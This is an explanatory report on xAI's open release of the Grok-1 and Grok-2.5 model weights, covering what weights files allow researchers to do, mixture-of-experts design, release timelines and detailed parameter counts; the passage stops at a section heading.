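# Open release of former flagship AI models: Grok-1, Grok-2.5 and their value for research

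## Model weights, flagships and two kinds of open release

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The companies that build the strongest models mostly keep them on private servers and sell access. A few have put an older model online for anyone to download once a newer one had replaced it as their top model, or was about to. The main cases come from xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 and, in August 2025, a model that Elon Musk calls Grok-2.5 but that is listed in its repository as Grok 2.

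In the ranking for 1 September 2026 in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the four highest-scoring models are closed and the next four are open. Researchers outside the leading companies who want to know how the top models work therefore have to study another model and infer from it. Whether a retired Grok is a good choice for this depends on exactly what xAI included in the release and on what the model has in common with today's closed models.

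### What a weights file is and what it allows

A neural network turns input into output through many layers of arithmetic, and the weights are the learned numbers in that arithmetic. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes them as billions or trillions of numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the system predicts text well. Weights are released as very large downloads. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) notes that Grok-1 came as a 318-gigabyte torrent. The repository for xAI's *Grok 2* holds 42 files totaling about 500 gigabytes.

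Running a model's weights takes code for the architecture, meaning the order and shape of the calculations, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) count a model as open-weight only if the developer supplies all of this and a user can obtain the full set of next-token probabilities for any input. Their definition doesn't require training data or training code, which developers seldom supply. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, which is why careful writers say "open-weight" rather than "open source".

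Most people instead access a strong model through a paid interface. They send text and get text back, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. That is enough to use the model or to show that some system can do a given task, but it is not enough for a good deal of research.

As text passes through a model, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, which are the starting point for explaining the model's behaviour from the inside. Commercial interfaces do not return activations or gradients, the values that show how a small change in each weight would alter the output. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) cites this gap in arguing for a shared research service that gives scientists both for open models. The probabilities a model assigns to words are also useful for research. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffs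 an old sweater with something else. To test for physical common sense, a researcher compares the probability of "leaves" with that of "water". The model's top guess may be neither word, so the text it writes may not show which of the two is more probable.

A researcher with the file can also edit the model, for example by switching off part of a layer or copying activations from one run into another, and see how the answer changes. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, does not always require the file. Some companies sell it as a service, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5 as an example, but the company chooses which methods to offer and keeps the resulting weights. Someone who has the file can train the model in any way they can afford, including to remove its safeguards.

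Experiments are easier to repeat on a downloaded model, because a company can change the model behind a product name at any time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, on which scores moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A downloaded file doesn't change, but output can still vary with the hardware, the software version and any rounding of the weights to save memory, so an exact repeat requires a record of those too. A local copy also comes without the hidden instructions and filters that a company adds to its product, so the experimenter knows that the behaviour is the model's own.

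### Pretraining, post-training and the product

Developers build a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, pretrained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions like it, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

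Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning then rewards some outputs and penalises others, based on human preferences or automatic checks, such as whether code runs. These methods have grown more elaborate. DeepSeek, for example, trains a separate specialist model for each field, including mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then trains one final model to imitate them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used.

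xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* describes the released model as the raw checkpoint from a pretraining phase that ended in October 2023, with no fine-tuning for dialogue or anything else. For that reason, the Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* warned readers not to expect good performance in chat. Researchers can still study how Grok-1 stores facts, but they can learn almost nothing from it about when a model refuses dangerous requests, since developers teach refusals mainly in post-training.

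Customers use a model through software that its weights file does not contain. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content filters and other software.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Grok-1 and many of the models that researchers might compare it with share a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model has, in every layer, a block called a feed-forward network through which each token passes. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with several parallel ones, the experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, write the output of such a layer as

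$$y = \sum_{n} g_n(x)\,E_n(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the incoming token, *Eₙ(x)* is the output of expert *n*, and *gₙ(x)* is the router's weighting for that expert. The weighting is zero for every expert the router doesn't select, so the model can skip those experts.

In a layer with eight experts, a router that keeps two per token might score a token at 2 for expert 3, 1 for expert 7 and 0 for the other six. It keeps experts 3 and 7 and converts their scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Expert 3 gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, and expert 7 gets 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 *E₃(x)* + 0.27 *E₇(x)*. A different pair may process the next token, or the same token in the layer above.

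OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the order just given, with the softmax applied only to the chosen experts' scores. Other designs apply the softmax to all the scores and then keep only the top experts. In the toy case, that would leave weightings of 0.46 and 0.17, and a weaker output unless the code rescales them. Someone who has the model weights but guesses the convention wrong will run a subtly different model, which is one reason a release needs to include the architecture code.

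The design lets a model store many parameters but compute with only a small share of them for each token. If each of the eight experts held 10 billion parameters and the rest of the model 4 billion, the model would store 84 billion parameters and use 24 billion for each token. The amount of calculation per token depends on those 24 billion, called the active parameters. Memory use depends on all 84 billion, because any expert may be needed next and so all of them have to be loaded.

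Grok-1 activates two of its eight experts, the same proportion as in the toy case. Newer models use a much smaller share. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates four of 128, and Kimi K3, the July 2026 flagship of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, activates 16 of 896, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion, or under 4%.

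The design also allows experiments that require the weights because a paid interface has no setting for them. Lo and colleagues, for example, overrode the router so that every expert in a layer processed the same token, then compared the outputs of the chosen experts with those of the experts that would normally have stayed idle.

### Former flagships, small siblings and models open from launch

A flagship is the most capable model a developer offers to users at a given time. A former flagship, in this report, is one that its developer has replaced and whose weights anyone can download. GPT-3.5 does not qualify because its weights are not available for download, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models are excluded because they were never the company's best. Grok-1 qualifies, although the published checkpoint is the base model and the version that users chatted with had further training.

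A small sibling is an open-weight model that a developer builds for release while keeping its flagship closed. It is usually much smaller than the flagship. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss pair and Google DeepMind's Gemma family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) introduces a generation of Gemma models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Krywko observes that both companies reserve their most capable systems for services they control.

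Some developers open the flagship itself, at launch or within days. DeepSeek posted the V4 weights alongside its technical report. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model and promised full weights by 27 July, and *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported that the company met that date. During the wait, which lasted less than two weeks, developers could not inspect, modify or run K3 themselves (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026).

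DeepSeek's previous flagship, V3, now passes all three tests for a former flagship, but it belongs in a different group from the Grok releases. DeepSeek's newer model, V4, is also open, while the newer Grok models are closed. Anyone who wants to study V4 can therefore download it rather than reason about it from V3.

Kimi K3 is probably the better choice for researchers who simply want a strong model to study, since it is open, recent and far more capable than the old Grok models. The advantage of a former flagship is that it comes from the same developer as a closed model that people want to understand, and it may share that model's design, data or behavior.

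### Five respects in which a proxy can resemble its target

A proxy is a model that someone studies to learn about another model, the target, which they cannot examine directly. The two can be similar in architecture, scale, pretraining data, post-training and deployment setting, but similarity in one respect is poor evidence of similarity in the others.

A company can change some parts of its architecture between generations and keep others. From V3 to V4, DeepSeek kept its expert design with minor adjustments but replaced the attention mechanism (the part of each layer that relates a token to earlier ones). It also replaced the ordinary feed-forward networks in the first few layers with experts that a fixed rule assigns by the token's identity number. A finding about V3's experts might well hold for V4, but a finding about V3's attention would need to be checked again.

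Scale means the number of parameters, stored and active, and the amount of training. Outsiders often have to guess the scale of the target model. When Google DeepMind compared Gemma with its rivals in a table, it could give parameter counts for the open models but had to leave the entry for Claude Fable 5, the closed leader, blank.

Pretraining data is even harder to compare, since companies rarely disclose it for either model. Sometimes the only visible link is a shared tokenizer. Gemma 4 uses Gemini's tokenizer, so both models split text in the same way, but this doesn't show how much of their training text is the same.

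Smaller open models released alongside closed flagships have an advantage in post-training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind o3, then one of its leading closed models, and reports that gpt-oss has a "personality similar" to that of the models in ChatGPT. Grok-1 has no post-training to compare with this.

The deployment setting covers the instructions, filters and tools around a model, and the people who use it. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems. Unlike many smaller models in the same family, a former flagship once ran in its developer's main product, so records of its public behaviour may exist to study alongside the weights.

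A former flagship is closer in scale to the developer's closed models and was once the real product, while a small sibling is usually closer to them in post-training and often in date. Neither kind of release gives much assurance about pretraining data.

Researchers can measure, up to a point, how much any of this likeness is worth. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no reading questions and recorded how strongly each leaned towards yes. They then deleted sentences from the prompt one at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed that leaning. For every pair of models, they calculated the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit on the other's would explain, with 1 as a perfect score. Models that gave similar answers were often influenced by different sentences. The median score was 0.72 for the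 leanings and 0.45 for the effects of deletion.

That gap looks smaller when questions are separated by their true answer, since two competent models will lean the same way simply because both are right. On questions whose true answer was yes, the scores were 0.50 and 0.43, and on those whose true answer was no, the gap disappeared. Agreement about reasons is still lower, though, and that is the agreement that matters for anyone hoping to explain one model by studying the internals of another.

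Models from the same developer were not always similar. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3, at 70 billion parameters each, matched closely, with 0.96 on leanings and 0.83 on deletions. But Llama 3.3 also matched the leanings of OpenAI's GPT-4o slightly better than OpenAI's own later GPT-4.1 did, at 0.85 against 0.84. The smallest model in the test, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, was a poor guide to every other model, including larger Qwens. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that anyone who relies on a proxy should measure how well it matches for the claim at hand. Their eleven models did not include a Grok. They also did not include any Claude or GPT-5 model, because those interfaces return no probabilities to compare.

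## What xAI released and what it has promised

xAI has published the weights of two flagships, Grok-1 and Grok-2.5, and Musk has promised two more, Grok 3 and Grok 4.2. The release lag in the table is the time between a model's launch as a product and the publication of its weights.

| Model | Launch | Weights published | Release lag | What the file holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | 135 days | Base model |
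| Grok-2.5 | 13 August 2024, or 12 December 2024 if it is the later version | 23 August 2025 | 375 or 254 days | Post-trained model |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Promised for about February 2026; still closed in July 2026 | More than 17 months | – |
| Grok 4.2 | In use by May 2026 | Promised by the end of 2026 | – | – |

### Grok-1

xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) introduced the chatbot on 3 November 2023 and described Grok-1 as the company's frontier model and the engine behind it. At first only a limited number of people in the United States could use it. Grok-1 was xAI's best model but not the industry's. It scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

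At the end of February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, which he had helped found, alleging that it had abandoned its original mission. On 11 March he posted that xAI would open-source Grok that week, and on 17 March the company put the Grok-1 weights online. That was 135 days after the launch announcement and, based on the date given in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk unveils xAI's first product Grok* (2023), 133 days after Musk's own "Just released Grok" post.

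xAI released the weights of Grok-1's base model for anyone to download while it was still offering Grok-1 as its best model. It announced the replacement about two weeks later, in *Grok-1.5*, and said that testers and existing users would get it "in the coming days". A news report of 29 March, *X.ai Showcases Grok-1.5 Generative AI Model Ahead of X Chatbot Upgrade* (2024), described deployment as still to come.

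Grok-1 was about to fall well behind Grok-1.5, though. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Grok-1.5 scored 50.6% to Grok-1's 23.9%, and it could process 128,000 tokens instead of about 8,000. xAI must have had most of this working by 17 March. When it announced Grok-1.5, xAI described the Grok-1 weights as a glimpse of its progress up to the previous November.

The released file may not contain the flagship model. According to xAI's *Model card* for Grok-1, the company fine-tuned the pretrained model on extensive feedback from people and from Grok-0, an earlier prototype with 33 billion parameters. The training data for the product version included material from xAI's "AI Tutors", the staff who judge the model's answers. The published checkpoint dates from before the fine-tuning. xAI had also told its first users to expect rapid improvement every week, so the model they were using by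 March 2024 probably differed even more from the October 2023 checkpoint.

Strictly speaking, xAI released only the base model of a flagship. Grok-1 still counts as a former flagship because the release includes the full result of pretraining, which is the expensive part, but the file is not a copy of the chatbot.

xAI also did not specify whether Grok-1's benchmark scores, which were identical in November 2023 and March 2024, came from the base model or the fine-tuned one. Someone who runs the released model and gets lower scores may therefore not have made a mistake.

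### Grok-2.5

xAI published its second set of weights on Saturday 23 August 2025, the day that Musk announced it on X, as Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported for Reuters. This one is clearly a former flagship. Notebookcheck reprinted an August 2024 announcement in which xAI called Grok-2 its "frontier language model". By the time of the release xAI had replaced it twice, with Grok 3 in February 2025 and then with Grok 4, which came out that July according to Open Source For You's *Elon Musk and xAI open source Grok 2.5* (2025).

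It is unclear which version of Grok-2 this is, because Musk and the repository use different names. In his post, quoted in BetaNews' *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, Musk called it "our best model last year". In the repository, xAI describes it only as "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". News reports such as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* used both names.

xAI deployed at least two full-size versions of Grok-2 in 2024. The first was the early preview in xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024), dated 13 August. In December, xAI began giving all X users a new version that it described as three times faster, more accurate, and better at following instructions and handling several languages. Developers could rent this version under the name grok-2-1212, and a separate model, grok-2-vision-1212, handled images. There was also a smaller model, Grok-2 mini, but a 500-gigabyte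 download makes that an unlikely candidate.

The December version seems the better guess. A half-step in the number suits an upgrade, and Musk would most naturally call the last version of the year the year's best. But this is an inference from a nickname, and xAI has not confirmed it. There is also slight evidence against it, since in May 2026 Epoch AI's *Grok 3*, a page in the research group's database of models, listed an xAI model dated 12 December 2024 as having closed weights. Epoch may have had a reason to treat it as a different model from the published one, or may just not have updated the entry.

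A researcher could narrow down which version xAI published by running the file on tests that others have already given to a dated version. For the December model, Epoch AI records 64% on the hardest level of MATH and 23% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that call for common sense. Similar scores would be some evidence that the file is the December model, but settling the question would also require scores for the August preview under the same conditions.

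Which version xAI released affects how useful old records of the chatbot are. If the file is the December version, a conversation saved from X in September 2024 came from a different model, and researchers can learn little from failing to reproduce it. The speed-up adds to the uncertainty, because xAI may have changed the model itself to make it three times faster, or only the software that ran it.

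The release lag also depends on which version xAI released. It is 375 days from the August preview and 254 days from 12 December, the date in the later version's name. Either way, xAI waited much longer than it had with Grok-1.

Unlike Grok-1, which xAI released only as a base model, Grok-2.5 includes post-training. xAI tells users to put their requests in the model's chat format, and a correctly installed copy should give its name as Grok. xAI did not release the base model for Grok-2.5. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks what developers disclose, lists that base as unknown and records no weights for it. Neither release therefore lets researchers compare the same Grok model before and after post-training, which would be the most direct way to see what post-training did.

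### Grok 3 and the six-month promise

When Grok 3 launched in February 2025, Musk said that xAI's general approach was to open the last version "when the next version is fully out", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk unveils xAI’s Grok 3*. He said Grok 2 would follow once Grok 3 was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* dates the idea to autumn 2024.

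The release took six months, and xAI missed one more date in that time. In early August 2025, Musk wrote that it was "high time we open sourced Grok 2" and that it would happen the following week, in a post quoted by the newsletter NextWave AI. The weights arrived about a week later than he had promised.

In the post announcing Grok-2.5, Musk also said xAI would open Grok 3 "in about 6 months", which pointed to late February 2026. Some coverage made this promise firmer. Open Source For You and Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* both reported that the release would come "within six months". These reports all go back to one sentence from Musk on X. The repository page for the released model has no commitment about Grok 3.

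Musk repeated the promise shortly before it was due. When asked on 8 February 2026 whether xAI would still open Grok 3, he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). SpaceX had acquired xAI less than a week earlier.

The date passed without a release. Epoch AI still listed Grok 3 as closed in May. In July, *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, on the aggregator site Daily News, summarised a Reddit discussion in which users complained that the weights had not appeared. That is a weak source by itself, but it agrees with Epoch's listing. By then Grok 3 had been out for about 17 months, already longer than the lag for Grok-2.5 on either count. If xAI published it at the end of 2026, the lag would be more than 22 months.

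Upheaval at the company may be part of the explanation. In March 2026, after a run of staff departures, Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up." An investor group's letter mentioned the post, and Bloomberg Government covered the letter in *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Preparing an old model for release takes engineers' time, and xAI may have had little to spare. This is a guess, and the departures do not explain why Musk reaffirmed the plan only weeks earlier.

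### Grok 4.2

In May 2026, BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reported that xAI also planned to open a newer model, with 0.5 trillion parameters, by the end of the year. It identified the model as v8-small, xAI's internal name for the one behind Grok 4.2, which was then in production. BestHub is also a secondary source, so the model's link to Grok 4.2 is less certain than Musk's quoted words about Grok 3.

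According to the same report, Musk criticised the model he was offering to give away, saying its training data had serious faults in quality, coverage and proportion. Its intended replacement, V9-Medium, was three times the size and used a large amount of data from Cursor, a code editor.

That replacement was probably Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it launched in July as the company's smartest model yet and was trained alongside Cursor. Grok 4.6 followed in August, and Musk promised Grok 4.7 would come three to four weeks later, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). LLMBase's model catalogue, *SpaceXAI AI Models*, now lists Grok 4.7 as the flagship. Grok 4.2 would therefore already be a former flagship when its weights came out, and the deadline for releasing them is 31 December 2026.

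If xAI releases only the base model, as it did with Grok-1, the same reservation will apply. The promise is ambiguous on this point, because "the 0.5-trillion model" could mean either the base model or the assistant that people used.

xAI's releases are hard to reconcile with the policy Musk described in February 2025. Taken literally, it meant that xAI would release each model once the next version came out, which by now would include Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.2, Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. When Musk described the policy, xAI had not released Grok-1.5's weights, although Grok-2 had replaced that model six months earlier, and the next weights it published were those of Grok-2.5. The policy looks like a statement of intent, with Musk choosing which model to release and when.

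In July 2026, xAI also open-sourced its command-line coding agent, a release that is easy to confuse with the model releases. The agent is software that sends requests to a Grok model. Its code contains no model weights, so the release does not give researchers Grok 3. Willison (2026) examined the code and turned one component, a tool for drawing diagrams, into a web page.

### Why xAI releases old models

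xAI itself has said very little about its reasons. In the post that released Grok-1, xAI described the files and the licence and gave no motive. Musk's August 2025 post gave none either. BetaNews wrote that he had acted in the name of transparency, and Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* that he had framed the release as a step towards greater openness, while noting experts' objections to the licence. But the two sentences that BetaNews quotes from the post only announce the release and the plan for Grok 3.

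Journalists have suggested other motives. TechRadar saw a deliberate contrast with OpenAI, whose strongest models stay closed. It also pointed out that releasing an old model could earn xAI goodwill, free improvements from outside developers and perhaps new customers, while its newest products stayed exclusive. Jiang, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, presented the Grok-2.5 release as part of a race with Chinese developers, who lead in open models.

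Of the possible motives, rivalry with OpenAI best fits the timing. xAI released Grok-1 less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding principles. He would have been open to an obvious charge of hypocrisy if xAI's own model had stayed closed.

The case is weaker for Grok-2.5. Musk's "high time" post came within days of OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models. NextWave AI puts OpenAI's release first, while Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* puts Musk's post first. Either way, Musk had announced the plan to open Grok 2 six months earlier, so OpenAI could have influenced the date but not the original decision.

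### Other developers

The closest parallel outside xAI is probably ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese search company Baidu. Baidu launched it as a closed model in March 2025 and published weights for a family of ERNIE 4.5 models on 30 June, about three and a half months later. It had released a faster version, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, in April, so the original was arguably a former flagship by June. Baidu had announced the 30 June date in February and kept to it.

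In the same week that Grok 4.6 came out, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller, open-weight sibling of its flagship model. Axios describes it as small enough to run on a laptop.

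## The architecture and size of Grok-1 and Grok-2.5

The Grok releases show the size and internal design of two models that the public had used. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning writer Raschka called Grok-2.5 "a rare look at a real production system".

The evidence for Grok-1 is xAI's own code, which the Chinese-language article *【马斯克开源GROK-1模型】意味着什么* reprints. The evidence for Grok-2.5 is a configuration file, a short list of dimensions and settings that a separate program reads to build the network. The file is a copy that a user re-uploaded to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the parameter count below serves as a check on it.

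The Grok-1 file holds only the base model, but the chatbot almost certainly has the same architecture, because fine-tuning normally changes the values of the weights, not their number or arrangement.

### A token's path through Grok-1

Grok-1's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The model first looks up each incoming token in an embedding table, which stores a list of 6,144 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The length of this list is called the hidden size, and it stays the same throughout the network. Each of the 64 layers adds two updates to the list, one from attention and one from the experts.

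Each of the 48 query heads in a layer's attention step turns the current token's list into a query of 128 numbers. The head compares this query with a key, also 128 numbers long, for the current token and every earlier one. It computes a score for each key by multiplying the query and key number by number and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to average another set of lists, the values. The 48 results are joined end to end into a list of 6,144 numbers again, which a final matrix mixes.

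The model has only eight key heads and eight value heads, so six query heads share each pair. This saves memory, because while generating text the model has to keep the keys and values of all the text so far, in every layer. That is 64 × 2 × 1,024 numbers per token, or 256 kibibytes at two bytes per number. With a separate pair for each query head, it would need six times as much.

The scores must also reflect word order, which xAI's code handles with rotary embeddings. These treat the numbers in each query and key as pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the score depends on how far apart two tokens are. According to xAI, the model can take at most 8,192 tokens of text.

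The token's list next goes to the router, a small matrix that produces one score for each of the eight experts. The code applies the softmax to all eight scores and then keeps the top two. Each chosen expert works as Lo and colleagues describe:

$$\text{Expert}(x) = W_{down}\,\big(W_{up}x \odot \text{Act}(W_{gate}x)\big)$$

Two matrices, *W_up* and *W_gate*, each expand the list from 6,144 numbers to 32,768. The function Act, which is GELU in Grok-1, leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The expert multiplies the two expanded lists number by number, so the second acts as a set of gates on the first, and *W_down* shrinks the result back to 6,144.

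After the last layer, the model compares the final list of numbers with every row of the embedding table. This gives 131,072 scores, which a softmax turns into a probability for each possible next token. Because Grok-1 uses the same table for input and output, the table counts only once in the parameter total.

### Counting Grok-1's parameters

These dimensions are enough to work out the model's size. Each expert has three matrices of 6,144 by 32,768, or about 604 million parameters in total, and each of the 64 layers has eight experts.

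| Part of Grok-1 | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 64 × 8 × 3 × 6,144 × 32,768 | 309.238 | 77.309 |
| Attention | 64 × (2 × 6,144 × 6,144 + 2 × 6,144 × 1,024) | 5.637 | 5.637 |
| Embedding table | 131,072 × 6,144 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Routers and norms | 64 × 12 × 6,144 + 6,144 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 315.685 | 83.757 |

The norms in the last row are rescaling steps. The experts hold 98% of the parameters. The rest of the network, including all of the attention, has about 6 billion parameters.

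xAI puts the total at 314 billion, about half a percent lower. It may have left out the embedding table, since the rest comes to 314.9 billion, and then rounded down. The company also describes 25% of the weights as active on a given token. That is the share of experts in use, two out of eight. Attention and the embedding table are always in use, so the share for the whole model is nearer 27%, or about 84 billion parameters.

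The main code file does not state the width of 32,768. The code calculates it by multiplying the hidden size by a "widening factor", taking two-thirds of the result and rounding up to a multiple of eight. The two-thirds compensates for the gate, which gives each expert three matrices where older designs had two. A widening factor of eight produces exactly 32,768, the width that Lo and colleagues list for Grok-1. The default factor in the file is four, which would make a model of only 161 billion parameters.

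The number of files in the download also supports this layout. *Grok-1 Weights Released*, from CAAI, an AI centre at the University of Kentucky, reports 770 files. According to the code, each layer needs 12 arrays: four attention matrices, three stacks of expert matrices, one router and four norms. The 64 layers therefore need 768 arrays, and the embedding table and a final norm bring the total to 770.

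The design uses 84 billion active parameters for each token, but xAI's example code runs all eight experts. It makes two copies of each token's list of numbers, puts both through every expert and keeps only the two results it needs, which takes eight times the necessary expert arithmetic. xAI acknowledges that this is inefficient and explains that it wanted a version people could check without specialised GPU code. The software that served Grok's users must have worked differently, and xAI did not release it.

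### Grok-2.5 and its dense branch

Grok-2.5 also has 64 layers, but its hidden size is 8,192. It has 64 query heads of 128 numbers each and, like Grok-1, eight key and eight value heads. Each layer has eight experts of width 16,384, and the router picks two.

The main novelty is a setting called "residual_moe", which is switched on. It adds an ordinary feed-forward network, 32,768 wide, beside the experts in every layer. Every token goes through this dense branch, whichever experts the router picks. The configuration does not specify how the two sides combine, but vLLM, an open-source program that runs both Grok models, adds them together and divides by the square root of two:

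$$y = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\Big(\sum_{n} g_n(x)\,E_n(x) + D(x)\Big)$$

Here *D(x)* is the output of the dense branch, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the ordinary mixture-of-experts formula. The dense branch is twice as wide as an expert, so it has as many parameters as the two chosen experts together. Half of each token's feed-forward computation therefore uses the same weights for all text, and the other half uses the experts that the router chooses. The dense branch and the two chosen experts have a combined width of 65,536, the same as the two chosen experts in Grok-1.

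| Part of Grok-2.5 | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 64 × 8 × 3 × 8,192 × 16,384 | 206.158 | 51.540 |
| Dense branch | 64 × 3 × 8,192 × 32,768 | 51.540 | 51.540 |
| Attention | 64 × (2 × 8,192 × 8,192 + 2 × 8,192 × 1,024) | 9.664 | 9.664 |
| Two embedding tables | 2 × 131,072 × 8,192 | 2.147 | 2.147 |
| Routers and norms | 64 × 12 × 8,192 + 8,192 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
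| Total | | 269.515 | 114.897 |

The total matches the 269.5 billion on a hosted copy of xAI's model page. It also exactly matches the 269,515,497,472 that the Hugging Face user kimjohn reported in *Parameter Scale of Grok-2* soon after the release. The lines of kimjohn's own breakdown add up to only 268.6 billion, because it gives too low a figure for attention, omits the routers and makes a tiny error in the norms. The stated total probably came straight from the files, in which case it is independent evidence that the re-uploaded configuration is right.

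The parameter count also shows that Grok-2.5 has separate embedding tables for input and output, whereas Grok-1 uses one table for both. The configuration doesn't specify this, but with a single table the total would be 268.4 billion.

The table lists 114.9 billion active parameters, and kimjohn gives 115.0 billion. A stricter count would be about 113.8 billion, because the model uses only one row of the input embedding table for each token. By any of these counts, Grok-2.5 uses a little over 42% of its parameters per token. It stores fewer parameters than Grok-1 but does more computation per token.

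The configuration also lists an original maximum text length of 8,192 tokens, a scaling factor of 16 and a current maximum of 131,072 tokens, which is 16 times the original. xAI probably trained the model on shorter texts first and then stretched its position encoding to cover longer ones. Many newer models limit most of their layers to a window of recent text, but Grok-2.5 has that setting turned off, so every layer can use all the preceding text.

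### Caps, norms and multipliers

Both models limit how large an attention score can get. In Grok-1, the code divides the raw score by the square root of 128, the length of a query, and then applies

$$s' = 30\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{30}\right)$$

The tanh function is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. A score of 10 becomes 9.6, a score of 30 becomes 22.8 and a score of 100 becomes 29.9, so ordinary scores barely change and none can pass 30. Engineers usually add a cap like this to keep training stable. Without one, one very large score can take nearly all of the softmax's weight, leaving the model almost no signal about how to correct it. Grok-2.5 has the same cap on attention scores, and it also caps the router's scores at 30 and the final next-token scores at 50.

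The norms also control size. Each one divides a list of numbers by the square root of their average square, a measure of their typical magnitude, and then multiplies each position by a learned factor. Many models apply one norm before attention and another before the feed-forward network. The Grok models also apply one after each, which controls the size of every correction before it is added to the token's list.

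A router can apply the softmax before or after choosing the experts. The order changes the combined weight of the two chosen experts but not the ratio between them. In Grok-1 the norm that follows removes this difference, so a programmer who rewrote the code with the wrong order would get practically the same model. The same mistake would matter in Grok-2.5, because there the experts' output joins the dense branch before the norm. In the toy example from the first section, the experts' weights add up to 0.63 if the softmax comes first and 1 if it comes after, which would noticeably shift the balance between the two branches. The configuration has no entry for this choice. The division by the square root of two applies to both branches alike, so the norm cancels it.

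Both models also multiply their embeddings and final scores by fixed numbers. A community version of Grok-1 on Hugging Face multiplies the embeddings by 78.38, the square root of the hidden size, and the final scores by 0.577, which is one divided by the square root of three. vLLM uses the same values by default. Grok-2.5 multiplies the embeddings by 90.51, also the square root of its hidden size, and the final scores by 0.5.

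The multiplier on the final scores changes the tokens' probabilities but not which token is most likely. If two tokens have raw scores three points apart, the higher-scoring one is 20 times as likely as the other without Grok-1's multiplier and about 5.7 times as likely with it. A copy of the model that left out the multiplier would still write plausible text, but a researcher measuring its probabilities would get wrong results.

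Both output multipliers equal the square root of the ratio of 2,048 to the model's hidden size. This could reflect how xAI chose its training settings. Developers often tune settings on a small model first, and a family of methods known as muP gives rules, including fixed multipliers, for transferring them to a larger one. A small model with a hidden size of 2,048 would explain both multipliers.

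That reading is speculative, because xAI has not explained either value and two values can fit a simple rule by chance. Grok-1 also divides attention scores by the square root of the query length, whereas textbook muP divides them by the length itself, so if xAI used muP, it used a variant.

### What outsiders have read into the design

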